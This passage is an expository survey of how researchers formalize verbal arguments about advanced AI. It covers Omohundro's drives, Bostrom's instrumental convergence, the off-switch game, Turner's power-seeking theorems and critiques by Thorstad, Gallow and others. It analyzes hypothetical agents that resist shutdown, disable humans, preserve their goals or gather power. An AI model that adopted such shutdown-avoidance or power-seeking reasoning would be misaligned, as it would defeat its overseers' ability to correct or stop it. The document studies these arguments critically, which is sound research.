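# Formalization as a check on informal arguments about advanced AI

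## What it means to check a verbal argument with a mathematical model

In the study of advanced AI, formalization means restating a verbal argument in terms of defined mathematical objects, so that someone can prove or refute its conclusion from stated assumptions. Most of the arguments concern what a highly capable AI system would do with a goal its designers gave it. It might gather resources, resist shutdown, prevent later changes to the goal, or satisfy the goal's literal wording while defeating its purpose. Philosophers and computer scientists first made these arguments in prose. Around 2015, a few researchers began building small mathematical models of them to see which conclusions hold and which assumptions they depend on.

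### The arguments in words

In an influential early version of the argument, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that such systems will try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, acquire resources and protect themselves from harm, even if no designer gives them a survival instinct. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) later reduced the argument for self-protection to a chess example, in which a machine that aims to play good chess should try to stay on because it plays none while it is off.

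An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the instrumental convergence thesis in the form that most later work cites. The thesis is that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's odds of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His main example is survival. An agent whose goal concerns the future can often do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom disliked calling this a "drive". He compared it to filing tax returns, which people do without having a drive to do it, because failing to file would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

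*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, and the inference from the first to the second is easy to miss. The first, Goal Realization, is that some things would help with a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Inferring Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization therefore requires an assumption about what else the agent values.

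### Argument, theorem and interpretation

Formalizing an argument like Omohundro's involves three separate things: the verbal argument, a theorem, and an interpretation. The verbal argument is about machines. The theorem is about mathematical objects, and its conclusion is true of them if its assumptions are. The interpretation is the claim that these objects stand for the things in the verbal argument. For example, the "agent" in the theorem might stand for an AI system, and a state it cannot leave might stand for being off.

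A proof establishes only its theorem. A reader can consistently accept the proof and reject the conclusion about machines by denying the interpretation step, which links the theorem to real systems. That step needs separate support, such as facts about how engineers build and train AI systems or experiments on those systems.

Evolutionary biologists have worked this way for much longer. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) describes "proof-of-concept" models, which test whether a verbal chain of reasoning holds together. In their view, the model itself tests the reasoning, while data show whether nature meets the assumptions. They also separate "critical" assumptions, which carry the content of the verbal hypothesis, from "logistical" ones, such as an infinitely large population, which keep the mathematics manageable. A false logistical assumption does no harm as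 long as the result doesn't depend on it. But if a critical assumption misses what the verbal hypothesis meant, the model doesn't test that hypothesis.

A biologist who doubts an assumption about how far animals disperse can measure dispersal. Assumptions about machines that nobody has built yet are harder to test, so the check depends more on the interpretation step.

### The mathematical vocabulary

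Many of the models use a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Suppose a robot has to carry coffee from a kitchen to a desk upstairs. Its states are the kitchen, the points along the way, "coffee on desk" and "coffee spilled". From the kitchen, it can take the stairs or the elevator. The stairs get it to the desk in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise lead to a spill. The elevator takes three steps and never causes a spill.

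The reward function gives each state a number, 1 for "coffee on desk" and 0 for every other state. The run ends when the coffee arrives or spills.

An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The stairs have an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the elevator has an expected utility of 1. An expected utility maximizer picks the option with the highest average, so this one takes the elevator.

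That comparison ignores time. Discounting shrinks later rewards. The modeler picks a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that arrives after t steps by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, the stairs are worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the elevator is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the elevator still wins narrowly. With γ = 0.8, the values are 0.64 and 0.512, so the stairs win.

A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected discounted reward. "Take the elevator" is optimal at γ = 0.9 and "take the stairs" at γ = 0.8. Calling a policy optimal describes its expected reward in the model and is not praise. Whether a trained system behaves much like an optimal policy for any reward function is a question for the interpretation step.

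### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarized the survival argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Checking the argument takes very little mathematics.

Suppose a person tells a robot to shut down while it is on its way to get coffee. If it complies, it gets no coffee. If it carries on, it gets the coffee with probability p. Let the coffee be worth 1 and everything else 0. Complying then has an expected utility of 0 and carrying on has an expected utility of p, so the robot carries on whenever p is greater than 0, even if p is one in a million. The slogan therefore holds in this model.

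Now suppose that defying a person lowers the robot's utility by c. Carrying on is then worth p − c, so the robot carries on only if p is greater than c. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, carrying on has an expected utility of 0.7, and the robot ignores the person. With c = 2, the expected utility is −1.1, and the robot shuts down. The slogan depends on the unstated premise that the robot values nothing except coffee. That premise fails in Thorstad's bank robbery.

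A penalty large enough to stop the robot in one task may be too small in another. Suppose the robot has an open-ended job that earns a reward of 1 at every step, starting now. With γ = 0.99, the stream of rewards is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If carrying on preserves the stream with probability p, it is worth 100p − c, where c is the penalty. The penalty of 2 that stopped the one-cup robot now works only when p is below 0.02. So the premise "the robot also cares about obeying people" is still too vague unless it specifies how much the robot cares, compared with the reward it stands to lose.

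### How a check can come out

In the coffee case, adding a missing premise makes the conclusion follow. Other checks have ended differently, and the first formal papers on Omohundro's drives show most of the range of outcomes.

Sometimes the claim follows from assumptions that its defenders would readily accept. The closest early example is *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016; first circulated in 2015), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The paper divides a model universe into regions. The agent assigns a value to the state of each region and adds up the values. It also holds resources, and having more of them makes more actions available. The paper defines a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in one region that may need resources up front but never leaves the agent with fewer, and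 that yields new ones at some point, much as solar panels give back the energy that went into making them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, a cheap lunch is available there, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resource-producing action in that region. If a plan leaves the region alone, adding the cheap lunch and using the proceeds elsewhere increases total utility, so the original plan was not optimal. A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. It still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most utility it could lose from changes to the region, which is the same comparison as in the coffee inequality.

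Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "partial confirmation" of Omohundro and concede that the theorems will look trivial to anyone he had already convinced. Their explicit interpretation step is that the theorems apply to real actions that produce more resources than they consume, if such actions exist. To support the claim that they do, Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a square meter of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. The model is weaker on survival. It places the agent outside its environment, and they admit that it can represent the agent's "death" only crudely, but they still conclude that powerful AI systems will probably have incentives to preserve themselves as well as to amass resources.

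Omohundro argued that a rational agent will protect its current goal, since future versions of itself are more likely to achieve that goal if they still have it. This argument needed further assumptions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalized it and found that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judges each future by the goal it will have then can do very well by replacing a hard goal, such as winning at chess, with a trivially easy one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds a third condition, that the goal must not itself endorse being changed, and notes that some standard learning algorithms violate the first two. The 2016 model also assumes that the agent always picks the best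 action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops this assumption and reports that an agent that optimizes imperfectly can drift exponentially from its original goal through self-modification, while an agent that only lacks knowledge does not.

For years, Servedio and colleagues recount, biologists assumed that indiscriminate altruism could evolve wherever animals stay near their birthplace, because their neighbors would be kin. A simple model showed that competition among those kin exactly cancels the benefit of helping them. The claim can hold only with further assumptions, for instance about the timing of dispersal and reproduction.

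A model can also contradict the claim it is used to check. Researchers proposed that female stalk-eyed flies prefer males with long eyestalks because the trait marks a Y chromosome that resists a selfish gene. In a mathematical model, females with that preference left fewer descendants than females without it, so the preference could not have evolved for the proposed reason. In AI research, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *The Off-Switch Game* "to explore the validity of these informal arguments", with Omohundro and the coffee slogan as their examples. The general claim that every rational agent has a reason to disable its off switch fails in their model, because a robot that is unsure what a rational person wants does better to leave the switch alone. They kept the game as simple as they could and left some features for later work, including any loss to the robot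 from disabling the switch.

The remaining possibility is that the theorem is true but is about something other than what the argument claims. This is the hardest problem to spot because the mathematics contains no error. Thorstad calls it "premise shifting" and says it occurs in the use of a well-known theorem on power-seeking. He argues that the theorem, whose proof he does not contest, supports a claim about agents avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needed a claim about agents seeking enough power to disempower humanity.

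### The coffee robot in dispute

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a public argument about the coffee robot among several prominent researchers in September 2019. It began with an article by Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered with an MDP in which the robot's only reward comes from coffee, a human has some small probability q of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If coffee is otherwise certain, leaving the button alone has an expected reward of 1 − q and pressing it has a reward of 1, so the optimal policy presses it for any q above zero. Russell correctly called this "a simple mathematical observation".

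LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave safeguard terms out of the objective, and compared the concern to worrying about cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, made a similar point. In the coffee model, both were raising c. Zador objected that killing people invites retaliation, which lowers the robot's chance of success, so he was changing p. Russell answered that nobody refutes 2 + 2 = 4 by pointing out that one of the 2s might have been a 3. He was right about the theorem, but his critics also had a point, because they were disputing whether anyone would build a machine that fits it, which the proof does not address. Russell's better argument was that designers already build systems around fixed objectives that omit things people care about, such as social media feeds that maximize clicks. LeCun countered that Facebook had noticed the problem and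 changed its objective, which Russell took as proof that the original objective had been wrong.

Alexander Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence at the time, thought both sides were confused. He wrote in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the exchange suffered "for lack of formal grounding". Neither a single reward function chosen by Russell nor a single safeguard chosen by LeCun could settle how worried to be. Turner thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and one's beliefs about which objective the agent might have.

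## Power-seeking: Turner's theorems about most reward functions

Turner wanted LeCun and Russell to debate how likely it is that seeking power is optimal. Settling that question requires a definition of power and a way to reason about an agent whose goal nobody knows. The analysis also has to cover a very wide range of goals, as the informal claim does.

The resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares falls short of that because its predictions depend on how much the agent cares about each region. They illustrated it with a toy world called the Bit Universe, which Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) examines in detail. Each region holds bits marked 1 (unspent), 0 (spent) or X (disordered). The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X and spends a unit by turning a 0 into a 1. It gives each region a weight and maximizes the weighted number of 1s. Suppose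 the region where humans live has weight 1 and another region has weight 2. Moving a unit of energy from the human region to the other one subtracts 1 from the weighted total and adds 2, so the agent strips the human region. If the human region has weight 3, the agent moves energy into it instead.

Thorstad objects that designers set these weights and could make the human one large. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had argued that even a large weight would not help, because the agent would push the region into an extreme arrangement, and human preferences are too complicated for such an arrangement to satisfy. They may be right, but their theorems do not support this further claim about human preferences.

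*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) fixes an environment and compares what is optimal there across all the reward functions an agent could have, rather than choosing one goal for the agent. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and most later power-seeking theorems build on it.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a reward function R plays the part of a goal. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the most expected discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can collect, so it measures how well the agent can achieve that goal from there. Averaging over many reward functions measures how well it can achieve goals in general. After two adjustments, the power of a state is

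POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over some chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it cannot influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total so that a reward of 1 at every later step counts as 1, whatever the discount rate. Without it, power would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

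Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state and stay there forever, or go to a hub, from which it picks one of three end states, A, B or C, and stays there forever. The reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. From shutdown, the agent gets shutdown's reward at every step, which averages 0.5, so shutdown has a power of 0.5. From the hub, it can pick the highest of three rewards, which averages 0.75, so the hub has a power of 0.75.

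These figures depend on the distribution. If the distribution contains only one reward function, and that function rewards only being in shutdown, then shutdown has the greatest possible power. Turner and colleagues pointed this out, so they needed a result that would still hold if the distribution changed.

### What "most" means

Their solution was to count rearrangements. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to shutdown, A, B and C in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. An agent so patient that only its final state matters chooses shutdown only if shutdown has the 4, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the other rewards. In the remaining 18 cases, the 4 is at A, B or C, so the agent avoids shutdown and goes to the hub.

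The split is the same for any four different rewards. If the agent values only coffee, one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, so there are four arrangements, and three of them favor the hub.

Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its reverse. This is stronger than the everyday meaning of "most" because it covers every orbit, whatever rewards a designer has in mind. But it is also weaker, because an even split qualifies and each rearrangement counts once, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with it. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be likelier than others.

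The result also depends on the agent's patience. A less patient agent also cares about the reward for the step it spends in the hub, so it compares shutdown's reward with (1 − γ) × the hub's reward + γ × the best of A, B and C. At γ = 0 it compares shutdown's reward with the hub's reward alone, so half the arrangements favor shutdown and half favor the hub.

### Copies of options, and the two main theorems

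To prove such counts for whole classes of environments, Turner and colleagues had to define when one set of options is larger than another. They describe each option by a visit record, the discounted number of times the agent visits each state under a given policy. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every record in the smaller set into a record in the larger one. In the example, swapping the names "shutdown" and "A" turns "end up in shutdown forever" into "end up in A forever", which is one of the agent's options from the hub. The options of ending up in B or C are left over.

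The swap also proves the result. If a reward function makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A gives a function that makes the hub best, because the highest reward is now reached through the hub. Different functions remain different after the exchange, so each function that favors shutdown has its own partner that favors the hub. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favor the hub as favor shutdown.

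One of the two main results, formally a pair of propositions, applies at every discount rate. If the options from one state contain a copy of the options from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. And if two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach any other way, the action leading to the region with more options is optimal for most reward functions. The visit records have to match step for step. In the example, the agent reaches shutdown after one step and A after two, so no renaming makes the records equal. Adding a corridor before shutdown would make them match.

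The other theorem is about agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the state or cycle of states where they end up, so delays in getting there no longer affect the comparison. If two sets of final cycles don't overlap and one contains a copy of the other, most reward functions favor ending up in the larger set.

These agents therefore tend not to stay forever in any one state when others are available. A robot may pass through the center of a room, but for most reward functions it won't stay there forever. Unlike the center of the room, shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, so an agent that tends not to stay shut down must tend not to enter shutdown at all. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, without its usual score. Walking into the ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving keeps thousands of final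 cycles within reach.

### Where the theorems stop

A state can offer more power and still not be worth visiting. Turner explained why in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* in late 2019, using an example from his coauthor Rohin Shah. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and leaves college open afterward. Trade school gives the student more power because all three careers remain available. But if every ranking of the careers is equally likely, a college career is best two times out of three, and in those cases going to trade school first would only delay it.

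Turner wrote that post to correct his reading of an early version of the paper. Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, had found a problem with its last theorem. The theorem linked the probability that a set of paths is optimal to the power those paths contribute. Turner conceded that the link was "a bit tautological", because the contribution was already weighted by that probability. He knew of no error in the proofs, but he softened his claims. The published version avoids the problem because its theorems have conditions that concern only the environment's structure. It also keeps a version of the trade-school example, as a proof that the claim "optimal policies seek power" is not true by definition.

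In a later forum exchange, a critic objected to Turner that few environments meet the theorems' conditions. The critic's counterexamples included environments with randomness, environments with cycles, and states where the agent can reverse its action.

Randomness is the most serious of these. The theorems formally allow it, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that when it is irregular, the options are hard to match. If one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random, Pac-Man can guarantee a particular final screen by walking into a ghost, but no policy that keeps him alive can guarantee one, so no renaming turns one record into the other.

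A small change to the example shows that this is more than a gap in the proof. Suppose the hub is unreliable, so that the agent reaches the end state it picks with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, 18 of the 24 arrangements still favor the hub. With rewards of 100, 99, 98 and 0, 18 favor shutdown and only 6 favor the hub. If shutdown has a reward of 98, the highest expected reward through the hub is 0.9 × 100 + 0.05 × 99 + 0.05 × 0 = 94.95, so the agent prefers shutdown. It also prefers shutdown when shutdown has a reward of 99 or 100.

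Cycles and reversible actions pose a milder problem. On a one-way street with five stopping places, the last of which is shutdown, a patient agent at the first place keeps the most power by staying, because all five places remain reachable. But the best place is farther along in four out of five arrangements of the rewards, so most reward functions favor moving on. Turner replied that most of these agents still never end up in shutdown, as his theorem on final states predicts. He agreed that the paper should have explained which condition the street violates: the two actions must lead to separate sets of final cycles. A reversible action also violates this condition, because an agent that can undo its choice still has all its earlier options. Permanent shutdown normally satisfies it. The critique therefore weakens general claims about power-seeking more than the narrower claim about avoiding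 shutdown, at least where outcomes are certain.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Trained systems are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues cautioned. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality but keeps the swapping argument. It covers any procedure that takes settings, such as a reward function, as input and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement turns every setting that leads to the first set into one that leads to the second.

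In their simplest case, Pac-Man faces three outcomes: a ghost, a cherry and an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to them in six ways. The ghost gets the 10 in two of these arrangements, and a fruit gets it in the other four. Each deadly arrangement has two partners in which Pac-Man survives, made by swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's. In general, if each setting that leads to one set of outcomes has n partners of its own that lead to another, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. The theorem therefore shows that more swaps guarantee a more lopsided count, which the 2021 paper had left open. With one shutdown state and three alternatives, n is 3, which gives the count of 18 to 6.

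The proof does not assume that the procedure has goals. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random counts as retargetable and avoids the ghost two times in three. An arbitrary rule with six numbered settings, only one of which picks the ghost, is also retargetable. A procedure that always walks into the ghost is not. The drawback of this generality is that "tends to seek power" here describes a procedure that picks at random as well as one that schemes.

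The count also depends on whether one rearranges the values of actions or of final outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. Rearranging the values of actions favors the four deadly actions by 4 to 1, but rearranging the values of outcomes favors climbing down, because a living player can reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over outcomes both more worrying and more useful in practice.

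Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better AI will be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing Atari games, never gets out of the first room, so changing its rewards cannot make it go elsewhere. A system that can explore three more rooms could fetch a sword from one of them instead of the key nearby. If it goes for the key, swapping the rewards for the two items makes it fetch the sword instead. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that real-world agents will also become more retargetable as they improve, and that once training can produce agents able to resist shutdown, most reward settings will produce agents that do. In the forum post *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner welcomed the move away from optimal policies, which he had come to consider "a red herring for alignment".

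### Trained agents

Counting all reward functions leaves out the effect of training, which selects among them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, added a simple model of that selection. They assume that the agent learns a reward function as its goal, and that everything it did in training was optimal for that goal. Many goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training, and they lead to different behavior only when someone moves the coin.

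Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can reach only states it never saw in training. Its training behavior doesn't constrain the rewards of those states, so rearranging them produces another goal that fits the training equally well. One of the states is shutdown, which gives its reward once. Others are "recurrent", meaning that the agent can keep returning to them and receive their reward each time. If a patient agent prefers shutdown to a recurrent state, shutdown must have the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards makes the agent prefer the recurrent state. With n recurrent states to swap with, n out of every n + 1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 percent when n is nine.

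To turn a share of goals into a probability, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits. They list this as a simplifying assumption and invite others to check how likely it is to hold. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks it is implausible. He imagines coming across an unattended albino snake, a situation his upbringing never covered. He could steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. Under the assumption, an agent in his place would be no more likely to walk away than to do any of the others, even if its training had taught it never to steal goats or garden snakes. He points out that current AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

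He is right that the assumption doesn't describe a system that generalizes. It treats the learned goal as a lookup table whose unseen entries are unrelated to the seen ones. Krakovna and Kramar's own example contradicts this, because the CoinRun agent learned a simple rule and applied it in new levels. But the rule was wrong, and its training rewards didn't reveal the error. The theorem can't establish how often this would happen with shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on these results, notes that Krakovna and Kramar still use an idealization, though theirs concerns compatibility with training instead of optimality. The paper leaves open whether today's most advanced systems treat shutdown as something to avoid.

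### Thorstad's three objections

Even if most agents avoid shutdown, they may not want to take over the world. This is the "premise shifting" objection from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad adds that shutdown avoidance bears on a later step in the argument for catastrophe, which is whether people could stop an agent that did want to take over. Seeking power in Turner's sense doesn't imply wanting to take over either, since such power only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to save the whales.

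The hub example has a related weakness. Nobody in it has asked the agent to shut down, and any useful machine would choose the hub until someone did. Not shutting down unprompted is different from resisting a person who tries to shut the agent down. Turner and colleagues do write that patient agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, but showing this requires including the people and their request in the model.

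A defender's best reply is that the theorem on final states covers more than shutdown. Suppose that taking control from humans leads to one set of final outcomes and leaving them in control leads to another. If the first set contains a copy of the second and the two don't overlap, most reward functions favor taking control. This argument could supply the missing step, but someone would have to show that the world has that structure. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* and Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) use decision theory to address the broader question. Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who cites the 2021 theorems as a proof of catastrophe, but it does not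 refute their result about shutdown.

His next objection, "threat durability", is that designers could easily remove the threat. They could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, such as nine ways of counting sheep, there are twelve possible end states including A, B and C. The highest reward is in Dreamland in nine of every twelve arrangements and behind the hub in the other three, so the method that favored avoiding shutdown by 3 to 1 now favors Dreamland by 3 to 1. Dreamland also has more power by Turner's definition, because the highest of nine random rewards averages 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the hub.

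Thorstad sees two ways to respond, and both weaken the argument. A defender can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers can solve the problem by building one. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike. But then counting states was the wrong method, and little follows from shutdown being a single state.

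The second answer is better, and a defender can build on it. An agent that wants coffee gets none in any of the nine Dreamland states. If those states all have the same reward, they amount to one outcome, and the count returns to 18 to 6 for the hub. Many goals that people would give a machine concern the outside world in this way. But this repair works only if A, B and C still differ in ways that matter to the agent. If they also amount to one outcome, the count is even. The result therefore depends on which differences matter to the agent, and the theorems take that as given.

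Thorstad's last objection, "motivational inertness", is that an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more bad rearrangements without making him any more dangerous. The same could be true of a decently trained AI system. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

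The strongest defense of the count treats it as a measure of how selective training has to be. Suppose training makes each arrangement that favors shutdown k times as likely as each arrangement that favors something else. With one shutdown state and N alternatives, the probability of getting an agent that favors shutdown is k/(k + N). The theorems give N, but k depends on how training works. For the three alternatives behind the hub, k = 27 gives 90 percent. For a million alternatives, the same k gives less than 0.003 percent, and reaching 90 percent requires a k of nine million. A large N is therefore a warning about any training method that selects weakly. Thorstad's example of the old woman suggests that k can grow along with N, because whatever taught him not to rob her also taught him not to blackmail her. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption sets k to 1 for situations that training never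 covered.

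## Power-seeking again: two decision-theoretic models with different verdicts

Turner's theorems and most of their successors describe an agent that collects rewards as it moves through an MDP. Tarsney points out that this limits their support for Bostrom's much more general thesis. He and J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, instead use general decision theory and assume an expected utility maximizer whose goals are unknown. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the published version of his earlier draft, concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false". Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses. Much of the difference comes from what each counts as an outcome and as power.

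### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign each "world" (a complete history of everything that happens) a number for how much Sia likes it. He constrains an observer's beliefs about these numbers in three ways. The expected number is the same, μ, for every world. The observer thinks each number is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. Learning the numbers for some worlds doesn't change the observer's beliefs about the numbers for the others.

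Under these constraints, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, because the difference between their expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative. So if Sia can only acquire resources or sit still, Sia is as likely to choose one as the other.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best. Gallow now also assumes that the utilities of all worlds come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). If an act might lead to many worlds, their high and low utilities partly cancel, so its expected utility tends to stay near the mean, μ. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is that world's utility, which is more often extremely high or extremely low. The best of three acts usually has a high expected utility, so acts that leave less to chance are best more often.

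The effect is modest. Suppose one act has a guaranteed result and each of two others is a fair coin flip between two worlds. The act with the guaranteed result is best with probability 0.37, and each of the others with probability 0.32. No act can be best more than half the time, because it beats any given rival only half the time. Gallow proves that each of n acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.25 for three acts.

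These comparisons among three or more acts apply to what Gallow calls "grand world" decisions, in which no world can result from two different acts. He thinks real decisions are like this because an agent may care about the act itself. For example, if Sia wants to calculate digits of π, it might not want to stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms.

Decisions with several stages produce a larger bias. Suppose Sia sees a new prize each day for five days and can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If each prize is equally likely to be its favorite, Sia waits on the first day with probability 4/5. A similar calculation favors keeping its current desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them leaves two possible worlds and changing them leaves one, so Sia keeps them with probability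 2/3 if all three worlds have the same distribution. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

### Why Gallow finds no bias toward power over people

Sia is therefore more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or allow more choices later. Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias toward eliminating or overpowering people. A plan to eliminate humans would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict, even if a world without them might be more predictable. That world might also contain fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions. And an act can be more likely than the alternatives but still improbable. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034,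 but is unlikely to pick either.

Gallow also doesn't think that a bias toward more choices is a bias toward survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, Sia has eleven plans, since it can stop before any of the ten rounds or play them all. Only one plan takes the safe option at the start, so if Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, it plays roulette in the first round with probability 10/11. The example shows that the option with more later choices can be the more dangerous one, but it depends on a safe option that leaves nothing more to choose. Usually, an agent that survives has more choices left than one that dies.

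Jeremy Gillen, who read the draft, objected that Gallow's model had no actions resembling technological improvement. He proposed an environment in which an agent edits a long list of numbers and can first improve its technology so that later edits have more effect. Gallow replied that there would be two opposing biases in this environment. More plans might begin with the improvement, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

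Gillen answered that the even odds between any two plans are irrelevant. Each plan that starts with the improvement can be as likely to beat another plan as to lose to it, even when nearly all the *best* plans start with the improvement. The prize game has this structure, since taking the first prize and waiting for the third are equally attractive on average, but Sia usually waits. Gillen also suggested removing both biases by making every result certain and keeping the number of available actions the same.

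In a small version of the problem, a number starts at 0 and an agent has two steps. At each step it can raise the number, lower it or improve its tools. Raising or lowering changes the number by 1, or by 10 after an improvement. An agent that wants the number as high as possible improves its tools first, because it can then reach 10 instead of 2. An agent that wants the number as low as possible also improves its tools first, for the same reason. There are nine possible histories, and three of them begin with an improvement. If Sia's desires for the nine histories are drawn independently from the same distribution, it has a one in three chance of improving its tools first, the same as for each of the other two first steps, so it has no bias toward improving them.

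Other commenters on the draft criticized this independence assumption, arguing that agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. The assumption does matter, because better tools help an agent that wants more of something, and Gallow's independent desires rarely have that form. Krakovna and Kramar also treated a goal as a list of unrelated entries in their theorem. That helped the case for shutdown avoidance, whereas the same kind of assumption here weakens the case for acquiring technology.

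### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities, and each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. Each position therefore has a set of lotteries that the agent can still obtain.

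Tarsney's agent has a utility function that is random in a weaker sense than Gallow's. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, which is the symmetry behind Turner's counts. The distribution must not exclude any range of utilities, and it must give zero probability to complete indifference. Tarsney does not require the utilities to be independent.

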